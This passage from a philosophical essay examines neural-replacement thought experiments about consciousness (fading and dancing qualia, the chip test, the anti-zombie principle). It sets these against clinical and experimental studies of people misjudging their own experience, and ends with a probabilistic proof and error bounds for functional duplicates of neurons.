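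Mallah accepts this result and argues that such mistakes are possible, using a thought experiment that removes parts of a brain instead of replacing them. The remaining piece receives exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. As the piece gets smaller, its consciousness cannot stay the same, and it is not plausible that it would vanish all at once. Its consciousness therefore becomes more and more partial, and the piece cannot tell. For example, when someone adds 23 and 45 in their head, the whole brain thinks that the sum is 68 and that there was no need to carry. A partial brain might have only "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_", along with the thought that there was no need to carry. It believes it has done a two-digit sum and does not know that the sum included 3 plus 5.

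Mallah, a functionalist, uses partial brains to answer Bishop. Mallah argues that a part that only replays a recording is equivalent to a missing part, with the right signals fed into the edges of what remains, so Bishop's robot loses its consciousness piece by piece and the rock never has any. But as Mallah points out, a dualist can say the same about silicon. Perhaps only the neurons ever contributed any experience, and Joe's consciousness becomes partial, as the partial brain's does, without becoming fainter.

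Chalmers could still say that the brain with clockwork vision is unhealthy. It would go on seeing red if someone took the red square away, so it has a functional pathology, and the principle about rational beings does not apply to it. Joe has no such defect. But in the clockwork case the part that forms beliefs about experience works perfectly, and the fault lies in its input. If a faulty input can excuse a false belief about experience, Block can say that Joe's input is faulty too, because it comes from silicon. The two patients differ only in that Joe's silicon would respond correctly to a different scene. The argument was meant to settle whether that difference is enough for Joe to experience the scene in front of him.

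## The dancing qualia argument and what reports of experience can show

Even if the fading qualia argument works, it does not rule out inverted qualia. Robot might look at a red apple and have the experience Dave has when he looks at a blue one. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument, in which one patient switches back and forth between neurons and silicon while looking at the apple.

### A tenth of the brain and a switch

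Suppose that Dave sees red and his isomorph sees blue. Between them are patients whose brains are 10 per cent silicon, 20 per cent silicon and so on, which makes ten steps from Dave to the isomorph. Chalmers thinks that red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. Write $D$ for the difference between the two experiences, and $\delta$ for the largest difference that someone who had both experiences would fail to notice. The claim is then that

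$$D > 10\,\delta$$

so at least one of the ten steps must be larger than $\delta$. The patients on either side of that step have the same organisation and differ in no more than a tenth of their brains, but their experiences differ noticeably. For simplicity, let them be Dave, who sees red, and a patient called Bill, who sees blue.

Surgeons now make a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Dave's head as a backup for the neurons it duplicates. Both circuits receive the same input, but only one at a time can affect the rest of the brain, and a switch determines which. While the neurons are connected, Chalmers argues, the silicon makes no difference to Dave's experience. When the surgeons flip the switch, Dave becomes physically just like Bill, apart from some idle neurons that the surgeons could destroy, so he should see blue. If they keep flipping the switch, his experience will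 alternate between red and blue, which is why the argument is named "dancing qualia".

Dave won't notice any change, because his organisation after each flip is the same as it would have been without the flip. He doesn't flinch, exclaim or lose his train of thought, however closely he is watching the apple. He also can't silently judge that the colour has changed, unless judgements can change while the brain's processing stays the same. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a large change, and concludes that isomorphs cannot differ in their experiences.

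The same method works against absent qualia. Somewhere on the way from Dave to an unconscious Robot, replacing a tenth of the brain must make experience noticeably duller, and a switch could turn the vividness up and down without the patient noticing. In 1995 Chalmers found this even harder to believe than Joe's slow loss of experience, because the change is immediate and striking. It is also harder to explain than the unnoticed gaps in consciousness that Mogensen describes, because Dave is conscious throughout.

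The circuit can be neither too large nor too small. If the surgeons swapped half of Dave's brain, someone could reasonably say that the switch created a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. With a smaller circuit, the change from red to blue takes more steps, and each step can be smaller. Even if the circuit is a tenth of the brain, the argument doesn't rule out very mild differences. Between dark red and a slightly darker red, there may be nine intermediate shades so close that no one could tell neighbouring ones apart.

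Some parts of the brain matter more to colour experience than others, which helps Chalmers's argument. In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Sebastián restates the argument using the core neural correlate of an experience, the part of the brain's activity that makes it this conscious experience and not another. The surgeons need to replace only the neurons involved in that activity. If those neurons are a small part of the visual cortex, a single small swap could change Dave's experience completely from red to blue.

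Chalmers admits some other exceptions. A circuit from a much faster or slower brain would not work normally in Dave's, so the argument does not show that a brain's speed is irrelevant to the colours it experiences. A switch also cannot change the patient's past, so for all the argument shows, someone born in the southern hemisphere might see green where a physical twin born in the north sees red. Colours at the edge of vision might also change while the patient is attending to something else. Chalmers thinks these possibilities are coherent but arbitrary, since it would be strange if experience depended on organisation in every case except these.

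### Whether anyone's experience changes

According to van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. Their patient, Bob, has a switch that selects between his visual cortex and a silicon copy. They call the whole system "CarboBob" when the biological cortex is in use and "SiliBob" when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue. Flipping the switch changes which system gives the reports, but it doesn't follow that either system experiences a change. If two people with different colour vision take turns at a telescope, neither sees the colours change.

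The visual cortex does part of the seeing, and the rest of the brain can't see an apple without it. Chalmers makes this easy to overlook when he describes the colours as dancing before someone's eyes, which suggests a spectator elsewhere in the brain who watches whatever is supplied by whichever cortex is connected.

Chalmers answers that the circuit has to be small so that the flip doesn't turn Dave into somebody else. Replacing a little of the visual cortex is unlikely to do that, and if a tenth of the brain seems too much, the surgeons can replace a twentieth. If Dave is the same person after the flip, then his experience has changed without his noticing, which Chalmers considers absurd.

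This answers the charge of equivocation. Van Heuveln and colleagues advise against counting individuals, because we can reasonably distinguish people by their physical make-up or by their organisation. But if there is only one person, that person's experience has changed. To prove that there is only one, Chalmers has to rely on how small the circuit is rather than on Dave's sense of being the same person, which would survive the replacement of three quarters of his brain just as well.

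The paper's account of memory is a bigger problem for Chalmers. To notice that the apple has changed colour, Bob has to compare how it looks now with how it looked before. On Chalmers's view, experiences are not physical states, so the brain cannot store them and must reconstruct them. Van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that it does this partly with the mechanisms that produced the original experience, including the visual cortex. After the flip, those mechanisms are silicon, so SiliBob both sees and remembers a blue apple, and as far as he can tell it has always been blue. A record elsewhere in his brain that the apple was "red" wouldn't reveal the change, because "red" is also his word for the colour he sees now.

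They add a version in which each flip replaces the whole brain with a copy made of the other material and destroys the old one. The new brain would be in the same state if the old one had never existed, so it cannot notice any difference between the old brain's experience and its own. Chalmers can agree, since he also thinks nobody notices. Replacing the whole brain also makes it much less clear that the same person exists throughout.

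Chalmers's opponents can still use the point about memory to explain how a rational, attentive person could miss the change, but this explanation has an odd consequence. We seem to see a traffic light change, without having to recall how it looked before. If a short stretch of time is present in experience all at once, the silicon must alter the whole stretch, so that the last half-second of red becomes blue as well. Someone who thinks the material of the visual cortex determines how everything looks should probably accept this.

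Chalmers also resists the idea that colours could change without our noticing because, if they could, they might be doing so now. The molecules in our neurons change all the time, and there was no selection pressure to keep anything constant that makes no difference to function. We assume our colours are stable because we assume we would notice if they weren't. Chalmers sees no principled reason why silicon should alter experience when these small biological changes don't. But a biological theorist can give one: a neuron keeps its chemistry when it exchanges some of its molecules for others of the same kind, whereas a chip lacks that chemistry. The worry that our colours are changing unnoticed is more serious for someone who thinks any physical detail might affect experience.

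Experiments show that people can miss large changes in what they see, but Dave's case is different. *What Panpsychists Should Reject* points out that those people could notice the change if they attended to it, while Dave could not. Sebastián calls experiences "supersimilar" if they differ in kind but nobody could tell them apart by having them, and doubts that it makes sense to call them different. The doubt is reasonable, but it comes close to assuming that every difference in experience must be detectable, which opponents of the argument deny.

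Sebastián also argues that panpsychists should expect qualia to dance. Panpsychism is the view that the basic constituents of matter have a mental or partly mental nature. If our experience depends on that nature, two circuits made of very different matter could produce different experiences even with the same organisation. Chalmers has expressed sympathy for both panpsychism and organisational invariance, but Sebastián thinks anyone who accepts one should give up the other.

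Chalmers once considered the dancing argument stronger than the fading argument. Mogensen reports that he now prefers the fading argument, but doesn't give Chalmers's reason. One good reason would be that Joe's mistake in the fading argument is about his experience at a single moment. He calls a faint pink vivid while he is looking at it, so the argument doesn't depend on how memory works or whether he is the same person he was a minute ago. The dancing argument is also weak against Mogensen's view that there may be no fact about whether Joe is conscious. On that view, a switch might take a patient from definitely having Dave's experience to not definitely having it, but would never give the patient a different experience that they fail to notice. Chalmers still needs the dancing argument, or something like it, to argue against inverted qualia.

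### What the patient's word is worth

Chalmers says that someone could in principle perform the switch experiment on him, and that we already know he would report an unchanging red and become even more convinced that organisation determines experience. He admits that this wouldn't be proof, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a similar procedure, the chip test, for testing whether a material can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace a person's brain with the material a piece at a time, checking at each stage whether the person has lost any conscious experience. If the person reports going blind when chips replace the visual cortex, for example, that is evidence that the chips can't support consciousness.

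With perfect replacement units, the patient's report is no evidence at all. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the chips support experience, and $R$ the patient's report that nothing has changed. The chips send the same signals whether or not $C$ is true, so the report is equally likely either way:

$$P(R \mid C) = P(R \mid \text{not } C)$$

By Bayes' theorem, then, $P(C \mid R) = P(C)$. Someone who thought beforehand that silicon had a 30 per cent chance of supporting experience should still put the chance at 30 per cent afterwards. Chalmers's growing conviction would be no better evidence, because he would become just as convinced if his colours were dancing.

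Imperfect chips could produce a different report, but it would be hard to interpret. If a patient says that half the visual field has gone, the chips are not sending the signals that the original neurons would have sent, because those signals would have led to the usual report. The surgeons have learned that their chips are poor copies. They could learn about silicon as a material only if they knew that losing experience tends to change the signals on which speech depends, and perfect copies prevent any such change.

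David Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the chip test cannot persuade the people it is meant for. Someone who doubts that silicon can support consciousness will not believe a fully silicon brain that says it is conscious, and has no obvious reason to believe a partly silicon one either. Schwitzgebel's objection to the fading argument has the same form. For example, chips might replace a region that normally produces feelings of thirst. Because the chips are good copies, and not because anyone designed them to deceive, the patient will sincerely report being as thirsty as ever, whether or not the feeling is still there.

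The problem remains under other theories of introspection. Some philosophers think a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, and so cannot be wrong about whether the experience is there. In that case, a patient who has lost the feeling of thirst is not really introspecting, though what they say sounds the same. Others think introspection is a fallible process, in which case the patient's introspection may have gone wrong. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel says that he and Block see little reason to trust introspection during such a swap, because the chips perfectly mimic whatever input introspection normally relies on.

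This objection is decisive against using the chip test on perfect copies, because the test relies only on what the patient says or does. It is less damaging to Chalmers, who asks whether an otherwise rational person could be so completely wrong about their own experience, rather than simply taking the patient's word for it. Someone who already finds such an error incredible can still be persuaded by his arguments, but the patient's testimony adds nothing to them.

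### Consciousness as a cause of what people say

One way to argue that experience cannot vary independently of judgement is to look at why people talk about consciousness. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle* (2008) takes this approach, beginning with zombies that are identical to us atom for atom but have no experience. When you attend to your own awareness, your inner voice may say "I am aware of being aware", and you can say this aloud or type it. Yudkowsky concludes that consciousness has physical effects, and that nobody could remove it and leave every atom where it was.

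Yudkowsky claims that whatever the word "consciousness" refers to is, among other things, what causes humans to talk about it. If something else causes the talk, it is unclear how the talk could be about consciousness. This doesn't imply that anything that talks about consciousness is conscious, since a chatbot might just remix what people have written.

Yudkowsky then imagines a switch across the room that someone says will end your consciousness. The switch isn't connected to you, but its gravity affects you very slightly. If it weighs one gram and is ten metres away, it accelerates the particles in your brain by about $6 \times 10^{-16}$ metres per second squared, which is far too little to stand out from the random motion of molecules at body temperature. After the flip, you will go on talking about your awareness for almost exactly the same reasons as before. Consciousness is among those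 reasons, so you should expect to remain conscious. The generalised principle is that a change should not end your consciousness if it leaves your inner narrative and its causes largely unchanged.

The essay ends by applying this to neuron replacement. A tiny robot swims up to a patient's neuron, surrounds it, learns to imitate it and takes over between one spike and the next. A character called Albert argues that the patient will still talk about consciousness for the same reasons, and must therefore still be conscious. Bernice replies that the robots are making an unconscious body talk. Charles thinks there is still a conscious person, but a new one, because the robots have replaced the original cause of the talk. Yudkowsky sides with Albert but leaves the reasons for later essays.

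Charles's point about causes also supports Bernice's position. The switch across the room left the neurons and their chemistry almost untouched, whereas the robots preserve only the pattern of signals. Consciousness survives the operation if it is that pattern, but if it is a kind of chemical activity in cells, the robots have replaced it with something else that has the same effect on speech. Anyone who says that the patient talks "for the same reasons" is assuming that the pattern is what matters.

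A physicalist can consistently hold that a computational duplicate of a brain, which goes through the same steps in a different material, has no experience. Physicalism implies that two things cannot differ in experience unless they also differ physically, which rules out Yudkowsky's atom-for-atom zombies. But a brain made of robots differs physically from the original in almost every detail, so physicalism allows the two to differ in experience.

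Even if the duplicate has no experience, it is no coincidence that it talks about experience exactly as we do, because it is a copy. The robots learned their behaviour from the neurons of a conscious person, and consciousness caused that person's talk about experience, as Yudkowsky says. Similarly, a photocopy of a letter that begins "I am in pain" has those words on it because somebody was in pain, though the photocopier feels nothing.

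Albert could object that a photocopier only repeats old words, while the patient will describe smells and sights that the original never encountered. That is true, but a copy can also produce new results. Mechanical tide predictors, whose gears were set to match past records of the sea, gave the heights of future tides even though they contained no water. Albert's better reply is that the robots have the causal organisation of the brain, whereas the gears lack that of the sea. This makes the robots much more like the original than a photocopier or a tide predictor is, but it shows that they are conscious only if that organisation is enough for consciousness, which is premise 4.

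Albert can also argue that the chemistry affects speech only through the signals that neurons send. Since robots could send the same signals, the pattern of signals seems to explain what we say about our experience, and the particular chemistry seems not to matter. Bernice can answer that the chemistry may cause our reports even if a substitute would cause the same ones, just as a match may have started a fire that a lighter could also have started. Her view is consistent, but it makes introspection look rather weak. If robots could replace the chemistry that constitutes our experience without changing any of our judgements, it is hard to see how we could tell from those judgements that we have the chemistry and not a substitute.

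Schwitzgebel, who distrusts the patient's testimony, still thinks that consciousness probably doesn't require neurons. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, he imagines a universe with at least a thousand species that make long-term plans, use complex language and cooperate on large projects. It would be suspicious if humans were the only conscious ones, just as it would be if we happened to live at the exact centre of the universe. If some of those species were made of silicon, the argument would give us a reason to think that silicon can support consciousness. The argument applies less clearly to the surgeons' patient, whose sophisticated behaviour is copied from a human brain and did not develop independently.

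## Studies of people who misjudge their own experience

Both thought experiments assume that a rational, attentive person will not be badly wrong about their experience or miss a large change in it. Chalmers says this holds "in every case with which we are familiar". But neurologists and psychologists have studied many people who seem to be badly wrong about what they see, including people with brain damage or eye disease and healthy volunteers.

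### Patients who do not know that they are blind

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own illness or disability. In Anton's syndrome, a visual form of it, a blind person believes that they can see. The Roman writer Seneca described a woman who suddenly went blind without knowing it and kept asking her attendant to move her because her rooms were too dark. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reviews modern cases. One patient mistook a comb for a small exercise book. When the examiner suggested that the book might be an image from memory, the patient answered, "I do see that there is an exercise book". Another could not tell how many fingers his doctor was holding up, but raised his voice to insist that he could see well.

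People with Anton syndrome are blind but deny it. The usual cause is damage to both occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex at the back of the brain. This damage alone does not explain the denial, because most people it blinds know that they are blind, as *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* points out. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man who could perceive only light after strokes in both occipital lobes, and who did not deny his loss of sight. Five years later, at 57, he had further strokes in the same region and developed Anton syndrome.

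It is often hard to tell whether these patients reason normally about other things. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man with old damage at the back of the left side of his brain and a new haemorrhage on the right. On his fifth day in hospital, after surgery, he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and could follow simple commands. He did not blink when something moved towards his eyes, but he said he could see, and he called a pair of scissors a white coat. On another occasion he misidentified a watch and insisted he had named it correctly. His doctors could not rule out delirium.

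Other reports have similar gaps. *Confusion in Acute Occipital Infarcts* (Plater, Green and Eluzai, 2026) describes a woman of 94 who felt around her table for objects while denying that she was blind. She twice scored 0 out of 30 on a cognitive test, but her blindness makes the score hard to interpret. In *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009), a woman of 83 walked into objects and gave a quick but wrong answer about her doctor's tie. She had mild dementia, which her doctors thought too slight to affect the diagnosis. A critic of Chalmers would do better to cite *An Atypical Presentation of Anton Syndrome in a Patient with Preserved Cognition* (2009), although it describes a single patient, who had lost their sight to advanced glaucoma and had also had several strokes.

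Some of these patients may also be less wrong about their experience than they seem. The patient A.M. in *Facial blindsight* was totally blind after strokes on both sides of the brain. He described an imaginary scene that drew on what he could hear, in which a person whose voice he heard wore red clothes and a green hat. If he was vividly imagining red clothes, he was right that he was having an experience of red and wrong only about its source. Michel and colleagues think this may explain some cases, but many patients describe no imaginary objects.

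Chalmers replies by exempting people whose belief-forming mechanisms are damaged. He says that "anything goes" in their condition, and that a patient might as well believe he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, is sensible in conversation and does not confabulate (invent false accounts without intending to deceive). This reply is reasonable for a man who cannot accept that he has misnamed a watch, but much less convincing for people who have lost only part of their sight.

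### People who have lost part of their vision

A stroke on one side of the brain can cause hemianopia, blindness in one half of the visual field. Michel and colleagues report that, depending on the study, between 19 and 88 per cent of these patients are unaware of it. The figure seems to depend partly on how soon patients are tested. One study tested them within a day of the stroke and found that 62 per cent were unaware, even though it excluded patients with psychiatric disorders, including dementia. The study with the lowest figure tested them within a week. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* cites a study of 479 patients with visual field loss in which 16 per cent did not complain of it, although patients can know about a problem without mentioning it.

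People with hemianopia rarely confabulate, and they often accept that half of their vision is missing once a test shows it, so their beliefs respond to evidence in the normal way. In one study, however, patients who were unaware of their hemianopia were also more overconfident about their answers to riddles than patients who were aware of it. This may be a sign of a wider problem, but one far less severe than a delusion.

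Hemianopia differs from Joe's condition in another way. People who have lost half of their visual field don't see blackness there, just as the rest of us don't see blackness behind our heads. They fail to notice that an experience is missing, whereas Joe has a faint experience and judges it to be vivid.

Patients who have lost their colour vision seem closer to Joe. When doctors showed one man objects of various colours, he said they were all greyish. He was astonished to learn that his colour vision had gone, and blamed the lighting. When someone asked whether it had been difficult to eat colourless food, he said you just know what colour your food is: "Spinach, for example, is just green". This is good evidence that a person can miss a very large change in their experience. But the man described his present experience correctly when he called the objects grey, whereas Joe would call red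 objects bright red even though his experience of them had faded. The case therefore bears mainly on the dancing qualia argument, which depends on Dave noticing a change, and much less on the fading argument.

Eye diseases that develop slowly also produce this kind of ignorance. Of 153 people with macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina, 56 per cent did not know that they had blind spots, even though some of these were about the size of a hand at arm's length. People can also be unaware of paralysis. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, between 10 and 18 per cent of people with weakness on one side of the body after a recent stroke do not know that they have it, typically after damage to the right hemisphere, while their other cognitive functions can remain intact. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* examines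 broken connections between brain networks, as well as local damage, as possible causes. But someone who wrongly believes that they can lift a paralysed arm may still be right about how the arm feels to them.

### Why a loss can go unnoticed

Michel and colleagues explain the visual cases with a theory on which people have to infer that their sight has deteriorated. The brain compares the signals it receives with the signals it expects, and generates an error signal if they differ. That error signal can change the person's beliefs about their own vision. On this "no news is good news" view, a person whose brain generates no error signal goes on believing that their vision is fine.

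This comparison can fail in several ways. Patients may mistake mental imagery for sight. The damage that removes vision may also remove the ability to form expectations about normal vision, leaving nothing to compare the new signals with. In slow diseases, expectations may change gradually as sight worsens. The system that forms beliefs about vision may also be faulty. The theory predicts that people should sometimes notice a partial loss more easily than a complete one, because enough of the system still works to detect a mismatch. Several patients did become aware of their blindness as their vision began to return. Ferreira and colleagues' patient admitted that his sight was poor at about the time he began to recognise objects again, and Maddula and colleagues' patient asked a nurse to light some candles when she may have regained some perception of light.

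If the theory is right, Chalmers's reply covers fewer patients than he suggests. A faulty belief-forming system is impaired in his sense. But when expectations have drifted, that system may be working properly and getting no signal that anything is wrong. Chalmers could count this as an impairment too, since something in the brain has gone wrong. But then he could no longer use Joe's sensible conversation as evidence that Joe is unimpaired, because a patient with hemianopia can be just as sensible. He would have to rely on the fact that Joe is a functional isomorph, which raises Block's complaint about what counts as a pathology again.

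The theory also fits Schwitzgebel's point that introspection could miss a change that didn't alter its input. If the chips were perfect, there would be no error signal, no matter how faint Joe's experience had become.

### Healthy people who miss a slow change

Chalmers's reply about impaired beliefs does not apply to healthy people, who also miss large changes, a failure psychologists call change blindness. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* explains that in the classic experiments, a brief blank screen, a scatter of small marks elsewhere in the picture, or some other distraction coincides with the change. People can miss a change without any distraction if it is slow enough.

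In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) showed people a cartoon living room in which a large central couch slowly changed hue. Participants knew that they would be asked a question, but not that the couch could change. Each saw one trial, which lasted a random time of up to 40 seconds. In the second experiment, participants used a colour wheel to report the couch's hue while it was still on the screen, then said whether they had noticed a change. Of the 198 people included in the analysis, 155 (78 per cent) had not. Some trials ended when the couch had changed very little, so this figure probably overstates how many people would miss a large change.

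The hues people chose tended to match an earlier hue of the couch. After the full 40 seconds, they were closest to its hue about 27 seconds before. Frey and Whitney attribute this to serial dependence, in which the visual system blends what a person saw recently into what they see now. They tested this explanation with 185 other people by suddenly turning the couch into a boat of the same hue just before the question. Serial dependence is weaker between different objects, so the switch should have reduced the error, and the average error did fall, from about 18 degrees on the colour wheel to less than 6. More people also reported a change (53 per cent), although some may have meant the change from couch to boat.

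The participants seem to have been paying attention. Frey and Whitney suggest that attention made them more likely to miss the change, because serial dependence is stronger for things people attend to. But if the explanation is right, the experiment doesn't count against Chalmers's principle. Under it, the participants' experience of the couch changed much less than the couch did, so they may have judged their experience quite accurately. To refute the principle, the experiment would have to show that their experience changed with the couch and only their judgements didn't. Choices on a colour wheel can't show this, because people choose according to what they judge the colour to be.

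### Colour at the edge of vision

In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) tested 160 people in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. The participants' only task was to explore filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal. The critical trial followed four ordinary ones and lasted 20 seconds. The whole scene was in colour for the first 7 seconds. Over the next 5, the headset gradually removed the colour from everything outside a circle centred on where the person was looking, and the surroundings stayed grey for the last 8. The experimenters then asked a series of questions, starting with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with whether the colours had been different.

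The researchers tested four sizes of circle, with 40 people for each. The smallest had a radius of 10 degrees, roughly 10 centimetres at arm's length, and covered less than 5 per cent of the visual field. With this circle, 30 per cent of people failed to notice that the colour had gone. The figure was 50 per cent for a radius of 17.5 degrees, 65 per cent for 25 degrees and 83 per cent for 32.5 degrees. People counted as unaware only if they answered no to every question and still said they had missed the effect after seeing a demonstration. Everyone could easily see the grey during the demonstration, so poor eyesight does not explain why they had missed it.

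It is unclear what these people experienced while the edges were grey. They may have seen the grey and forgotten it, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that anyone would forget such a striking loss so quickly. Their brains may have filled in the missing colour, in which case there was little change in their experience to notice. Or their experience may never have had much colour at its edges.

The last possibility would be the most awkward for Chalmers. Nearly everyone believes that they see colour across their whole visual field. If they are wrong, healthy and rational people constantly overestimate the colour in their experience, much as Joe does. Cohen and colleagues favour this view and call our sense of a richly coloured visual world largely incorrect. But Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, applied a detailed model of human vision to natural scenes and found no large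 qualitative difference in how the centre and the edges represent colourfulness. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues that failures in tasks of this general kind may reflect a limit on how complex a decision people can make rather than poor perception. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, a 2026 review, leaves open whether the brain fills in the edges all the time or only when they matter to what someone is doing.

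Chalmers can also point out that his principle covers only people who are paying attention, and that he already allows for unnoticed changes at the edge of vision. The second experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports him. They asked 20 people from the first experiment to watch for the loss of colour and press a button when they saw it. On average, these people could detect it about half the time when the coloured circle had a radius of 37.5 degrees, so they noticed changes that most people in the first experiment had missed. The changes they still missed were near the limits of the display, which ended at about 45 degrees to either side, and the colour was completely absent for only one second. Dave, in the switching case, is looking straight at the apple. Frey and Whitney cite studies in which people missed changes to objects they were attending to and even looking at directly, but a change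 in an object is again not necessarily a change in experience.

In all of these studies, either the brain or its input has changed, whereas the surgeons keep the brain's functioning and its input the same. A defender of Chalmers could treat this as evidence for him, because every known case of someone misjudging their experience involves such a change. But researchers can recognise a mistake only if they have a way to check it. They know that a patient is blind because the patient walks into furniture, and that the edges of a scene were grey because they programmed the headset. Someone who misjudged their experience while their brain and its input were working normally would pass every test, and researchers would count them as accurate.

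## When a graph of local units can stand in for the brain

The thought experiments all suppose that a brain goes on working normally while surgeons replace its parts. That supposition depends on premise 1, that a graph of units captures everything about the brain that affects behaviour. From a precise version of that premise, one can prove that replacing the units with exact copies would preserve the patient's behaviour. But the proof needs conditions that a real brain may not meet, and copies good enough to meet them may be hard to build from anything but neurons.

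### What the proof requires

Divide time into short steps of, say, a millisecond. Unit $i$ has an internal state $s_i(t)$, which includes everything about it that could affect what it does later, such as its voltage and the strength of its synapses. It also has an output $y_i(t)$, which travels along its outgoing edges. Its input $u_i(t)$ consists of the outputs of every unit with an edge leading to it, plus any signals from the senses. The unit updates by a rule of the form

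$$\big(s_i(t+1),\; y_i(t+1)\big) = F_i\big(s_i(t),\; u_i(t),\; \xi_i(t)\big)$$

where $\xi_i(t)$ is random noise. This is Chalmers's rule for functional organisation, with noise added and each unit's inputs limited to what its edges and the senses supply. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers notes that simple changes to his general model of computation allow for chance.

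A replacement unit doesn't need the same insides as the neuron, because only its output reaches the rest of the network. What has to match is its local behaviour, which we can write as the probability of each possible next output, given everything the unit has received and sent since the operation at $t=0$:

$$K_i\big(y_i(t+1) \mid u_i(0), \ldots, u_i(t),\; y_i(0), \ldots, y_i(t)\big)$$

These probabilities assume that the unit starts in the state the neuron was in when it was replaced. The probabilities depend on the whole history of inputs, so they include the effects of learning. If fifty signals in quick succession strengthen a synapse, the neuron will respond differently to the fifty-first, and the unit must do the same. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, similarly counts a unit's changes to its own state as part of its output, because they alter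 its later responses.

The proof is by induction over time. Let $H(t)$ be a complete record of every unit's output and every sensory signal up to time $t$. Suppose that the original network and the network of copies give each possible record the same probability, as they do at $t=0$. The record fixes what each unit has received and sent, so $K_i$ gives the chances of its next output, and these are the same in both networks. If the units' noise is independent, the probabilities multiply:

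$$P\big(H(t+1)\big) = P\big(H(t)\big)\; E\big(x(t+1) \mid H(t)\big)\; \prod_i K_i\big(y_i(t+1) \mid H(t)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the probability that the body and its surroundings supply the sensory signals $x(t+1)$. It also doesn't depend on what the units are made of. Every factor on the right is the same for both networks, so they also agree at $t+1$ and, by the same reasoning, at every later time. This establishes premise 3, that the patient behaves and reports as before. The proof covers patients with any mixture of neurons and copies, because a neuron the surgeons leave alone keeps its local behaviour.

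The multiplication fails if units share a source of noise. Suppose two neurons each fire half the time, but a common fluctuation, perhaps in their blood supply, makes them always fire together. A third neuron fires only when it receives signals from both, so it also fires half the time. If copies with independent noise replaced the first two, each copy would still fire half the time, and testing them separately would reveal nothing wrong, but the third neuron would fire only a quarter of the time. The remedy is to treat the fluctuation as an input to both units.

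The proof would also fail if it left out learning, though not always immediately. Cao allows that we might ignore learning if we wanted to duplicate a brain for only a few hundred milliseconds, but she adds that even then a neuron's changes to itself may matter for adaptation and stability. Dave's case lasts much longer, for a whole basketball game. Neurons also form new synapses, so the graph needs an edge wherever a synapse might form, with a strength of zero until it does.

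### How exact the copies have to be

No real copy would match its neuron perfectly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any copy, so that whatever has happened so far, the probability it gives to any set of possible next outputs is within $\varepsilon$ of the neuron's. Now imagine running the two networks side by side and matching their random draws as closely as possible. Until they diverge, each copy has at most a chance of $\varepsilon$ of doing something different from its neuron at the next step. With $N$ units and $T$ steps, the chance that any copy has done so is at most $NT\varepsilon$. For any behaviour $B$, then,

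$$\big|P_{\text{copy}}(B) - P_{\text{brain}}(B)\big| \le N\,T\,\varepsilon$$

A human brain has about $8.6 \times 10^{10}$ neurons, and a second contains 1,000 steps, so $NT$ is $8.6 \times 10^{13}$. The bound stays below 1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-14}$ over a second, or about $10^{-19}$ over a day.

A bound above 1 is useless, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If the copies are less accurate, this reasoning can't rule out a change in the patient's behavior, but it doesn't show that there would be one. The bound is also very strict, because one misplaced spike anywhere in the brain counts as a failure.

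A copy of a brain should match the original statistically, doing the sorts of things the brain might have done about as often as the brain would have done them. Requiring a spike-for-spike match would be too strict, because even the original brain would fail that test. If someone could return it to exactly the same state and run it again, noise would soon make some neuron fire that had stayed silent the first time.

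In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers defends this standard against the objection that brains are continuous and computers are not. Noise limits the precision any biological process can rely on. If noise swamps everything beyond, say, the $10^{-10}$ level on some suitable scale, then approximating the brain's state to the $10^{-20}$ level loses nothing the brain could have used. In a system where tiny differences grow, the approximation may still behave differently on a particular occasion, but slightly different noise could have made the original behave the same way. Chalmers concludes that, for duplicating our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". In a note he recommends imitating the distribution of the noise as well, in case rounding biases the results.

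Small biases in the copies can add up across the brain. Suppose that each neuron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing in any millisecond, independently of the others. The brain then produces about 86 million spikes per millisecond, and chance typically moves the total up or down by about 9,000. If every copy fires 0.1 per cent too often, $\varepsilon$ is only one in a million, but the brain of copies produces 86,000 extra spikes per millisecond, far outside the normal variation. If half the copies fire too often and half too rarely by the same amount, the total is normal. So it is not enough to test copies one at a time and accept any with a small error, because the errors also mustn't tend in the same direction.

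Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. A process might take a millisecond longer in the copy, or two parallel processes might be slightly less synchronised. On this view, functional similarity comes in degrees, so the question of how much difference a perfect duplicate could tolerate is badly formed. The small differences accumulate as surgeons replace more neurons. Experience might then change "first a little, then a lot", and we have no reason to think that it stays the same.

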